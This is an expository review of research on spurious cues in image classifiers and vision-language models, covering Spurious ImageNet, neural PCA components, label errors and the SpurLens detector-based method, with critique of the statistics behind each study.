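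Removing the green from the body of a European green lizard hurt recognition badly. Rotating patches of the books on a bookcase changed the prediction to "tobacco shop". Blurring the keyboard and desk around a desktop computer improved accuracy, an early sign that the presence of a cue can reduce accuracy.

The accuracy losses of a ResNet-50 and of DeiT-Small, a transformer of similar size, correlated at r = 0.724. This is better evidence that the models rely on the same cues than the correlation of class gaps, because the alterations affect only one region and each result is based on 65 images. One passage in the appendix gives both this figure and the 0.69 as r², but the analyses report them as r.

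However, 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs are core, so the correlation may mostly reflect that both models recognise, for example, a lizard by its body. Large regions may also matter more than small ones for any model. In many cases, rotating the patches reduced the ResNet's accuracy but barely affected the transformer's, so the architecture made a difference.

In the second check, Wang and colleagues varied the number of images taken from each end of the ranking. They state that their results are stable, but give no figures. Stability would mean that ten is not an especially favourable choice. It would not rule out shared image difficulty, since the fifteen highest-ranked otters include the ten highest-ranked ones.

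### Studies that changed the training data

Studies that varied the training data give stronger support for its role. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that training on more diverse data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several of the natural test sets. The gains were small, about 1 to 2 points for the best models. A larger dataset did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness slightly below zero. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites earlier work in which training on a random subset of a dataset changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

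CLIP is a useful test because it differs from an ordinary classifier in both training data and training method. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared versions trained on several collections and found that those trained on large web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet photographs with their captions had no effective robustness. Learning from captions is therefore not enough to make a model robust.

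*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that fitting the model to ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average robustness. Wang and colleagues likewise found that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly when they trained a new linear layer on ImageNet on top of its frozen features.

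*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) tested BiT, a non-CLIP model pre-trained on JFT, a large Google image collection. When used zero-shot, BiT matched CLIP's effective robustness, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. Neither model had been fitted to ImageNet, so neither could have learned which backgrounds go with which ImageNet labels. This supports the view that data matters, but also suggests that the last stage of training can undo some of the benefit of a varied dataset.

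*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) warns that using ImageNet accuracy as the only baseline can exaggerate CLIP's advantage, because the other models were trained on ImageNet and CLIP was not. These studies also measured accuracy on new collections of images, which differ from ImageNet in more than their spurious cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* used a different measure that tests the cues more directly, and also found that models pre-trained on larger datasets tended to be less vulnerable.

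Zero-shot CLIP's class gaps had the weakest correlation with those of other models. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its perception is "fundamentally different", but the way it uses class names may also contribute. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP is less affected by spurious cues than linear classifiers are, but is much worse at handling ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and text inside an image. Errors from either source can change a class's gap even if they are unrelated to its spurious cue.

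Together, these studies support the claim that the training data strongly influences a model's biases. The results on adversarial training contradict the further claim that the method matters little.

### When the cue lowers accuracy

In about 56 of the 357 classes (15.7%), the average gap was negative, meaning that models did worse on images in which the cue was strong. Wang and colleagues' main example is "car wheel", whose spurious cue is the car's metal body. Models were 54.2 points less accurate on its high-ranked images than on its low-ranked ones.

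Many of the smaller negative gaps may be due to chance. If every class had a true gap of 20 points and a standard error of 17 to 20 points, 12 to 16% of classes would show a negative gap. The errors are smaller for classes that models recognise almost perfectly, so the share due to chance is probably lower. Chance is very unlikely to explain "car wheel", whose gap is more than 70 points below that of a typical class.

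Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to spurious feature collision, in which a cue that is spurious for one class is tied more strongly to another. They found that 63.8% of the spurious features they identified are core for some other class. For example, a car body is a spurious cue for wheels because it often appears with them, but it is a core feature of convertibles.

Each logit is a weighted sum of unit activations, so a feature that raises the correct class's logit can raise another class's logit more. In an invented example, the class "car wheel" has weights of 1 on a wheel unit and 0.5 on a car-body unit, while "convertible" has weights of 0.5 and 1.2. A close-up of a wheel activates the wheel unit at 3 and the car-body unit at 0. The logits are 3 for "car wheel" and 1.5 for "convertible", so the network correctly predicts "car wheel". A picture of the whole car activates both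 units at 3, which raises the logits to 4.5 and 5.1, and the network predicts "convertible".

The car body raised the logit for "car wheel" but still caused the network to miss the official label, so a negative gap is compatible with ordinary reliance on the cue. Wang and colleagues describe collision as a second harm of relying on spurious features, but in this example removing the reliance would leave "car wheel" further behind "convertible". If the car body had no weight for "car wheel", that logit would stay at 3 while the logit for "convertible" remained at 5.1. The error arises because the photograph shows two objects but has only one accepted label in ImageNet.

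Collision causes real errors when the cue is spurious for both classes. If water were tied more strongly to beavers than to otters, a network might label a swimming otter "beaver" even though there is no beaver in the picture. The 63.8% figure doesn't cover such cases, because it includes only cues that are core for another class.

A shared cue need not produce a negative gap, because networks can learn which of several objects in an image usually determines its ImageNet label. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that 87% of "desktop computer" images also show a monitor and 78% show a keyboard. A model that recognised every object and picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label only 29.9% of the time. Two strong networks matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had evidently learned patterns in how the images were labelled.

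### Finding label errors

Since collision often involves a second object, classes with negative gaps are worth checking for faulty labels. Wang and colleagues inspected the highest-ranked training images in the classes with the most negative gaps. Many of these images showed another object, such as a car, a monitor or a spider, more prominently than the labelled one.

They then checked the validation images against the ReaL labels, which Beyer and colleagues collected to record every ImageNet class in an image. By these labels, 14% of all validation images contain multiple objects. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, the share was 80% among the top tenth of each ranking and 8% among the bottom tenth. Across all classes with a gap below −20 points, it was 42% among the high-ranked images.

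The contrast is large but based on few images. A tenth of a class's validation set is five images, so the five classes together have 25 at each end of the ranking. The percentages correspond to 20 of 25 images and 2 of 25.

Beyer and colleagues' labeling method may also have exaggerated the difference. They used six models to propose labels for each image and, if all six agreed with the official label, kept it as the only label without human review. This left 24,889 of the 50,000 images for human annotators. In a class with a strongly negative gap, models often reject the official label on high-ranked images, so most of these images would have gone to annotators. Low-ranked images, on which models tend to agree with the label, were more likely to keep a single unchecked label, even if they showed a second object.

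Some images with several labels also contain only one object, because ImageNet has near-duplicate classes. Beyer and colleagues mention "laptop" and "notebook", and "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Counting labels would treat a laptop with both labels as multiple objects.

A newer set of labels avoids the first problem. Trained annotators went through the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that 33.3% of the images need more than one label, compared with 14.9% by its count of the ReaL labels. Part of the increase comes from a more exhaustive search for objects. Repeating the comparison between high-ranked and low-ranked images with these labels would show how much of the contrast comes from the selective checking.

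Volkov and colleagues also judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong, including the labels of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. That averages six wrong labels among a class's fifty validation images, and such errors could affect positive gaps as well. A picture labelled "otter" that shows no otter may well show no water either, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking. If three of the ten lowest-ranked images were mislabelled in this way and none of the ten highest were, a model that correctly identified every animal would have a gap of 30 points without relying on water.

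### Cropping to the object

Wang and colleagues suggest repairing training images that have a prominent second object by automatically cropping them to the labeled object. They average the heatmaps of the class's core units and keep only the pixels with values above 0.9. They draw a rectangle around these pixels, enlarge it by 20% in height and width, and extend the shorter side to make a square. Ideally, a cropped "car wheel" image shows the wheel and little of the car.

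The method depends on the heatmaps, which the workers checked only for the 20% of images in each class with the highest activations. A wheel that takes up a small part of a car photograph probably activates the wheel unit only weakly, so the heatmaps may be least reliable for the images that most need cropping. Wang and colleagues suggest that segmentation models, which outline objects, could replace the heatmaps. They show examples of successful crops but do not measure whether training on cropped images improves a classifier.

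Cropping can also remove useful context. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each validation image to its largest annotated object, four networks trained or fitted on ImageNet lost 8.7 to 11.0 points of accuracy. The networks had learned from whole photographs, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar framing. A network trained on tight crops could similarly do worse on whole photographs.

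A simpler remedy for evaluation is to accept any correct label, as Beyer and colleagues do. Answering "convertible" for a picture of a convertible would then count as correct even if the official label is "car wheel". Recomputing the spurious gaps this way would separate classes where a cue misleads models from classes where the official label is incomplete.

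## Is the cue alone enough to make a model name the class?

The spurious gap measures what happens when the object is present but its usual cue is missing. A photograph of an empty lake is the opposite case, with the cue but not the object. A model may fail to recognise an otter on a rock, label an empty lake "otter", or do both, so each error needs its own test.

In the invented otter network from earlier, one of the two errors can be fixed without fixing the other. The otter class has weight 1 on a fur unit and weight 0.8 on a water unit. An empty lake activates the water unit at 3, so its otter logit is 2.4, and the network classifies the image as an otter if no other class has a larger logit. Raising the fur weight to 2 would lift the otter logit for the otter on the rock from 3 to 6, above the marmot logit of 4, but the empty lake's otter logit would stay at 2.4.

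In the 2023 paper *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues at the University of Tübingen used real photographs to test cues without objects across ImageNet. They call a spurious cue harmful if it can trigger the class when the object is absent.

### Class extension and shared features

Neuhaus and colleagues use the term "spurious class extension" for cases where a model applies the class to pictures that show only the cue. Many training photographs of hummingbirds also show a bird feeder, and several networks label a feeder with no bird on it "hummingbird". They also label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Accuracy on the ordinary test set does not reveal these errors, because the test set contains few feeders without hummingbirds.

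A spurious shared feature appears with two classes, but more often with one of them. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks classify many fountains that have jets as fireboats. This error lowers test accuracy because "fountain" is an ImageNet class.

The fountain example resembles the spurious feature collisions that Wang and colleagues described, but the jet may not be spurious for both classes. Singla and Feizi asked whether a pattern is part of the object's definition, and by that standard a jet is arguably a core cue for a fountain. The network would then be giving more weight to the jet as a spurious cue for a fireboat than as a core cue for a fountain.

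Hummingbird feeders can cause both kinds of error. They have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear with bees. Networks label a feeder "hummingbird" both when it is empty and when it has bees on it, even though the bees are clearly visible and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

### From single units to directions

To find such cues, Neuhaus and colleagues used combinations of units, which they call neural PCA components, instead of the single units in the earlier studies. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most.

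They start from the contribution of each unit to the logit of class c:

u(i) = w(c,i) · r(i)

Each image thus has a list of 2,048 contributions, which add up to the logit except for the class's constant, b(c). They next compute the mean contribution ū(i) over the training images of the class and subtract it, so that the list describes how an image differs from the class average. The covariance matrix records which contributions rise and fall together:

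C(i,j) = Σ [u(i) − ū(i)] · [u(j) − ū(j)], summed over the training images of class c

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions that PCA looks for. The images of the class vary most along v(1), and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to all earlier ones. The position of an image along direction l is

p(l) = Σ v(l,i) · [u(i) − ū(i)], summed over the units i

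The 2,048 directions form a complete set of axes, so these positions contain all the information in the original list. Adding up the contributions again therefore gives the logit exactly:

α(l) = p(l) · Σ v(l,i), summed over the units i

logit of class c = α(1) + α(2) + … + α(2048) + [Σ ū(i) + b(c)]

The part in square brackets is the average logit of the class's training images, so it is the same for every image. Each α(l) is how much one component raises or lowers the logit relative to that average.

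Suppose a class has only two units, both of which respond to bird feeders. The main direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the other is (0.8, −0.6). On a picture of a feeder, the units' contributions exceed their class means by 1.5 and 2. The position along the main direction is 0.6 · 1.5 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.5, and the entries of that direction sum to 1.4, so α(1) = 2.5 · 1.4 = 3.5. The position along the other direction is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so α(2) = 0. The first component therefore contains the feeder's whole effect on the logit, which was split between the two units.

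### Why variation can reveal what an average hides

The earlier studies kept the five units with the largest mean contribution to each class, which favours patterns that appear in most images. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%.

Suppose a feeder unit contributes 6 to the logit in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest. Its mean contribution is only 0.9, but its standard deviation is about 2.1. A unit for the bird's body might have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If five units respond to parts of the bird, the feeder unit drops off a list ordered by mean, but ranking by variation puts it first.

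It also helps that the components are at right angles to each other, so no two can point in the same direction, whereas several units can respond to the same pattern and take up most of a top-five list.

A method that looks for variation can also miss a cue. If a cue contributed equally to every image of a class, subtracting the mean would move it into the constant in the decomposition, and no component would show it. A list ordered by mean contribution would put such a cue near the top, so the two methods are partly complementary.

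### Starting from a grey image

A component can vary a lot without affecting the logit. If its entries sum to zero, moving along it raises some contributions and lowers others by the same total. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore computed a picture for each of the 128 components with the most variation in each class, and used these pictures to choose ten for a person to inspect.

Each picture starts as a uniform grey image. The procedure changes it over 200 steps to make α(l) as large as possible, keeping the Euclidean length of the total change to at most 30. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, is about 0.08 per value. Like the feature attacks of Singla and Feizi, the method needs an adversarially trained network. Those attacks began with a training photograph, so they could exaggerate a feeder already in it. A grey image contains no feeder, so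 any that appears must come from what the network has learned.

They then measured the probability the network gave the class for each finished picture and kept the ten components with the highest values. If a picture shows a feeder but no bird and still gets a high probability for "hummingbird", that is good evidence that the cue can make the network predict the class.

A machine learning researcher inspected the ten components for every class. For each component, the researcher saw the generated picture, the five training images with the largest α(l), and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly lay off the object.

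This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The earlier studies collected 25,000 answers, also at about 45 seconds each, or roughly 310 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed these and removed any they disagreed on, which left 322 components in 233 classes. The second person did not review the components the researcher had not marked, so the procedure guards better against wrongly marked components than against missed ones.

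### Did the single-unit studies miss these cues?

Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 of their 233 classes for a test set. The single-unit studies had reported no spurious cue for 46 of these 100, including hummingbird, koala, freight car and leopard.

The 100 classes all come from the newer method's findings, so they can't be used to find what that method missed, or to conclude that the older method misses nearly half of all cues. The older studies reported cues in 357 classes. At most 187 of these are among the 233, so at least 170 classes have a spurious unit but no spurious component.

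The criteria explain much of this difference, because the older studies looked for any spurious cue and the newer one looked only for harmful ones. The older studies also relied on a majority vote of five paid workers, examined five units per class instead of ten components, and used a different adversarially trained network.

To remove the last two differences, Neuhaus and colleagues computed their top five components on the network that Singla and Feizi used. For all 1,000 classes, they compared these components with that network's top five units by measuring how similar the most strongly activating training images were across components and across units. The components covered a wider variety of images by three measures of visual similarity.

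The units also repeated the same images more often than the components did. In the three worst classes for units, the top-five lists contained 28, 24 and 24 pairs of identical images, compared with 10, 8 and 5 in the worst classes for components. Three of the five units for "badger" had the same five top images. For "groom", four of the five units responded to nearly the same pictures, yet the workers had judged three of those units spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two. The components for "groom" separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

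This is convincing evidence that an inspector wastes less time on duplicates when using components. It is weaker evidence about how many cues each method finds, because it measures how varied the images are. Neuhaus and colleagues say they find more spurious cues on the shared network, and they support this with examples such as the hummingbird's feeder and the hands holding king snakes.

### How sorting nine million photographs produced a test set

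Neuhaus and colleagues also used a component's contribution, α(l), to rank the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection separate from ImageNet. They looked near the top of the ranking for pictures that showed the cue without the object. OpenImages has few pictures of some cues, such as hummingbird feeders, so they also searched the photo site Flickr for those.

The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 classes, with one cue per class. Two people had to agree that each image contained the cue but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to have wrongly assigned the image to that class. The classifiers were ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5, ConvNeXt-B and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that supplied the components.

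Because of this last condition, the dataset cannot show how often a feeder causes a network to predict "hummingbird". A photograph of a feeder would be excluded if all four classifiers handled it correctly. The dataset does show that the error occurs with real photographs in all 100 classes, without the artificial noise of the earlier experiments.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags, without consulting any model. Their adversarially trained network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the building pictures "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". That is 21 errors in 30 pictures. The rate is high, but the test covered only three cues, and the network is right on just 57.4% of ordinary ImageNet images.

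They also used an image generator to add cues to existing photographs. Adding graffiti to a picture, but no other sign of a train, changed this network's answer to "freight car". The rest of the scene stayed nearly the same, but the network guided the edits towards the new answer, so the result shows only that adding a cue can change the answer.

### Scores by training data

Neuhaus and colleagues compare models by the area under the curve (AUC). For "hummingbird", this is the chance that a model gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random validation image of a hummingbird than to a random one of the 75 pictures that show only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They average the scores over the 100 classes.

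Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a mean AUC of 0.630. It scored far below 0.5 on the classes "bookshop" (0.332), "flagpole" (0.279) and "Band Aid" (0.246). It usually assigned a higher flagpole probability to an image of a flag without a pole than to an image of a real flagpole. Using this network to help choose the images probably lowered its score, but Singla and Feizi's adversarially trained network, which wasn't used to choose them, reached only 0.651. These results agree with separate evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious cues.

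The other models show the effect of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some networks are first trained on it and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the usual 1,000 classes. The scores below are from 2023.

| Model | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
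| ViT-B (AugReg) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |
| Swin-B | – | 0.877 | 0.808 |

The larger collection has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so training on it encourages a network to tell a flag from a flagpole. Fine-tuning usually removes part of this benefit. Neuhaus and colleagues say this happens to the Swin models too, but their figures show those models improving.

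ConvNeXt-L gained the most from the larger collection. Its starting score may have been low partly because it closely resembles ConvNeXt-B, which helped select the images.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mainly from the training set rather than the classifier, because all models trained only on the 1,000 classes score poorly. But these models' scores range from 0.748 for a ResNet-101 to 0.882 for a transformer called VOLO-D5, excluding the adversarially trained networks. That spread of 0.134 is larger than the table's largest gain from ImageNet-21k pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which is 0.107, so architecture and training procedure evidently matter as well.

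### What a high AUC can conceal

The AUC only compares probabilities, so a model can score well and still give the wrong answer. Suppose it gives every real quill a probability of 0.95 and every page of handwriting 0.8. Its AUC for "quill" is a perfect 1, yet it labels every page "quill". The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gives that label to most of the 75 pictures of handwriting (71% according to the paper's text, 76% according to a caption). The share of wrong labels would be a useful second score for every class.

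A low AUC can have more than one cause. For "puck", the AUC in the same analysis was 0.69, and the network labelled all 75 cue-only pictures "puck". Many of the real puck images look much like the cue-only ones, because the puck is tiny or out of view among the ice hockey players. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned to recognise a puck.

The AUC is also computed for only one class at a time. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) reports that another classifier labels some pictures in the hummingbird set "sulphur butterfly". Such a classifier could have a good AUC for "hummingbird" and still name an animal that isn't in the picture. The paper's remedy is to generate new cue-only pictures that consistently fool several classifiers, so the pictures are again chosen because classifiers fail on them.

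### Newer tests of image models

Later researchers used Spurious ImageNet to test whether a system can recognise that a picture belongs to none of its classes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods that give each picture a familiarity score. The simplest uses the probability of the most likely class. With this method and a ResNet-50, a real image from the 100 classes scored higher than a cue-only picture 83.1% of the time. It scored higher than an unrelated picture, such as a house number, 94.9% of the time, so familiar cues make a picture from outside the classes harder to reject.

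Their own method compares a picture's features with averages for groups of training images. It reached 85.3% with the ResNet-50 and 85.5% with DINOv2-S, a newer network that learned its features without labels. Even with DINOv2-S, a threshold that accepted 95% of the real images also accepted 54.4% of the cue-only ones. These figures can't be compared with the AUC scores from 2023, because those scores use the probability of one particular class and compare each cue only with images of that class.

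*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) supports the finding about bees on feeders. It used generated pictures that clearly showed one ImageNet object next to something that is not an ImageNet class. The extra item often led a model to name a third class that was not in the picture instead of the visible object. The models did not make random errors on generated pictures without the extra item, so flaws in the images are unlikely to explain this. Large transformers such as ViT-L/16 were also strongly affected.

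### Asking a vision-language model what it sees

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture, so it can be given the same test with a question such as "Can you see a hummingbird in this image?" *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a collection of web images for pictures that lead such models to answer "yes" when the object is absent. The search covered 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. For three models, it found more than 950,000 such pictures in over 19,000 groups of similar images.

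An object detector checked that the object was absent from the pictures. People reviewed ten pictures per object from one model's results and found that 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real.

Augustin and colleagues then tested the pictures on models they had not used in the search. On average, the pictures fooled one model built on CLIP 60% of the time, Qwen2-VL-72B 18% and Llama 3.2-VL 11%. The lower rates do not simply come from answering "no" more often. Qwen2-VL-72B correctly answered "yes" for 85% of pictures that contained the object, compared with 83% for the CLIP-based model. A version of Qwen2-VL with a language model about a tenth as large was fooled 19% of the time, so size made little difference.

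They also built a harder benchmark from pictures that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. On the pictures without the object, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" 76.7% of the time and PaliGemma 2, a smaller model, 40.9%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better. As with Spurious ImageNet, the pictures were chosen because other models had failed on them, so the rates do not carry over to everyday photographs.

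Many of the groups have an obvious explanation. For example, a model reported a ptarmigan in images of bare mountainsides, where the bird lives. Others are hard to guess, such as the photographs of beads in which one model reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest the cause may be a product called "leopard beads", although the beads in these photographs do not have a leopard pattern.

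## Can language models and object detectors replace the human annotator?

The single-unit method and neural PCA both produce unnamed patterns, so a person has to look at pictures to identify each pattern. A program can skip this step if it starts with a name, such as "water". It can then check every otter picture for water and sort the pictures by the result.

Wang and colleagues sketched the simplest version in an appendix. It uses CLIP, which can compare a picture with any written word because it was trained on captioned pictures. A researcher writes down a candidate cue and ranks the pictures by their similarity to that word. If the model under test is equally accurate at both ends of the ranking, the researcher discards the cue. Trying another word takes almost no effort.

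They also suggested keeping the network's units but having a program label them. A segmentation model would outline the class object, and a unit whose heatmap lay mostly outside the outline would count as spurious. They reported no experiments with either idea. They see the human role as a strength, because a person sees the cues and decides which ones a model should ignore. They put the work at 30 to 40 seconds per class, or about ten hours for ImageNet.

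CLIP compares a word with the whole image, so similarity to "water" may rise because of a riverbank or even the otter. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) builds a working system around an object detector, which looks for one named thing at a time. The paper uses this system to test whether vision-language models miss objects or report objects that aren't there (hallucination).

### From a class name to a ranking

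Hosseini and colleagues first give GPT-4 only the name of an object, such as a fire hydrant, and ask for objects and background elements that commonly appear in pictures of it. They collect 32 candidates, remove duplicates, and then ask GPT-4 about each remaining candidate, including whether it can exist without the object and whether it is part of the object. They use other questions to remove candidates that a detector could not mark in a picture, such as sunlight, and those with obscure names, such as a liana.

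These filters are stricter than the definition of a spurious cue. One removes pairs that nearly always occur together, and the example in its instructions is trains and railroads. Rails are not part of a train, so by Singla and Feizi's standard they are a spurious cue, and probably a strong one. But few pictures show a train without rails, so there would be little to compare the other train pictures with.

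Next, OWLv2, a detector that accepts any written name, searches every image for the remaining candidates. It draws a box around each find and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1. The score of an image for a cue is the highest of these confidences:

score of image x for cue f = highest confidence of any box labelled f, or 0 if there is none

An image with storm drains detected at confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 therefore scores 0.7. This score depends less directly on the size of the cue than a neural feature's activation does, although small cues are harder to detect. Each cue also has its own ranking, which avoids averaging unrelated cues such as water and fences. One weakness is that all images without a box score 0, so their order at the bottom of the list is arbitrary.

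Hosseini and colleagues then take the K highest-ranked and K lowest-ranked images and ask the model under test three differently worded yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it sees a fire hydrant. The spurious gap for that cue is the share of "yes" answers on the highest-ranked images minus the share on the lowest-ranked. They repeat this for every cue and keep the one with the largest gap.

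They measure recognition on images that contain the object and hallucination on images that don't. K is 50 for ImageNet and 100 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of 80 kinds of object.

### Recognition and hallucination rates

Llama-3.2 recognised the fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes, but in only 83% of pictures from unusual settings such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

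The table below gives the percentage of "yes" answers with and without each class's strongest cue. The ImageNet figures are averages over the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. The COCO figures cover 79 categories for recognition and 76 for hallucination.

| Model | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
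| Qwen3.5 (datasets exchanged) | 96.9 / 86.4 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

The row for Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, differs from the published summary, where the model's COCO and ImageNet results seem to have been swapped. The summary gives recognition rates of 96.9% and 86.4% for COCO, a gap of 10.5 points, and hallucination rates of 18.8% and 1.9% for ImageNet. But in the paper's class-by-class results, the recognition gaps average about 13.6 points on COCO and 10.5 on ImageNet, the reverse of the summary, and the hallucination gaps are reversed too. The paper also states that cues make hallucination on ImageNet at least 18 times as frequent for every model, which is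 true only if the Qwen3.5 results are swapped back.

For GPT-4o-mini on ImageNet, the increase from 0.2% to 5.2% is 26-fold, but that factor depends on only about 30 of the 15,000 answers for the low-ranked images. A rate of 0.15% or 0.25% would also round to 0.2%, and would make the increase 35-fold or 21-fold. The difference of five percentage points is less sensitive to such small changes.

The errors do not depend on the yes-or-no format. Hosseini and colleagues also asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail. It mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of the pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

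### Picking the largest of many gaps

Keeping only the largest gap inflates the result, even if no cue has any effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 78% of pictures, whatever else they show. With 100 pictures at each end, the standard error of one gap is

√(2 · 0.78 · 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points. A single gap would average zero, but the largest of 16 independent gaps averages about 1.77 standard errors, or 10.4 points.

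Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect with random rankings. For each class and model, they ranked the images at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, the random rankings gave a gap of 10.6 points, very close to the calculation above. The detector's rankings gave a gap of 20.4 points.

The next table shows the recognition gap in points for the chosen cue, and then the gap from random rankings. The last column uses the older ranking from Hard ImageNet, which Moayeri and colleagues built from neural features that people had labelled.

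| Model | ImageNet | COCO | Hard ImageNet | Hard ImageNet, older ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.7 / 5.0 | 15.2 / 8.7 | 5.9 / 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 17.7 / 9.4 | 14.8 / 8.6 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 15.7 / 8.4 | 16.0 / 8.4 | 13.2 / 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 / 8.3 | 20.4 / 10.6 | 12.6 / 9.1 | 6.3 |

Subtracting the random gap leaves 9.8 points for GPT-4o-mini on COCO, about half the original figure, and 6.2 to 7.6 points for the other three models. On ImageNet, the remainder ranges from 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL to 8.3 for Llama-3.2. On Hard ImageNet, only 0.6 points remain for Qwen2-VL. This difference could well be chance, since the dataset has just 15 classes.

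The subtraction probably removes too much. If one cue has a true gap of 20 points and the others have none, that cue will usually be chosen, and chance will add little to its gap. The amount subtracted should be larger if many more than 16 cues pass the filters, but smaller to the extent that cues rank images in similar ways, as "snow" and "snow shovel" do.

Hosseini and colleagues take their larger gaps on Hard ImageNet as evidence that their method is more effective than past work. The comparison is uneven, because the older method has only one ranking per class, which wasn't chosen for having a large gap. After subtracting the random gaps, the automated method has smaller gaps than the older ranking for all four models. The subtraction is rough, so this doesn't prove that the older ranking is better, but the published comparison gives no good reason to prefer the new method.

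Hallucination has no random baseline, but chance probably matters less there. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" for 0.3% of random ImageNet pictures without the object. At that rate, if chance alone produced all 16 gaps, the largest would average about 2 points, compared with the 5 points observed.

Another test doesn't require choosing a cue. Qwen2-VL falsely detected the object in 9.5% of Spurious ImageNet's pictures, which contain only the cue, compared with 1.1% of random ImageNet pictures. The rates were 11.0% and 2.1% for Llama-3.2, 12.5% and 2.2% for LLaVA-v1.6, and 3.2% and 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Neuhaus and colleagues did not use any of these models to select the pictures.

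Waterbirds provides a similar check for recognition, with a cue that its makers chose. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models a list of birds that count as waterbirds. Qwen2-VL then classified 96.0% of landbirds correctly on land but only 64.0% on water. Gender, the known cue in CelebA, had little effect on whether the same model recognised blond hair, which it did for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. The model had not been trained on CelebA's hair labels for this test, so it had less opportunity to learn that blond people in the dataset are mostly women.

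Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models directly. Each model is tested on its own strongest cue, and chance inflates some models' gaps more than others'. On ImageNet, the random gap was 5.0 points for Qwen2-VL and 9.4 for Llama-3.2.

### How far people agreed with the programs

People checked the detector in two studies. In the first, they looked at the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for each of 20 COCO and 25 ImageNet classes and marked whether the cue was present. They agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO images and 90% of the ImageNet images. Agreement was higher for the lowest-ranked images (96% on COCO and 95% on ImageNet) than for the highest-ranked ones (89% and 84%).

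Checking the bottom of the ranking is especially useful because the workers who validated the older neural features saw only the top fifth of each class. But the check covers only ten images at each end, while the gaps use 50 or 100. If only 30 images in a class contain a cue, at least 20 of the "top 50" must lack it.

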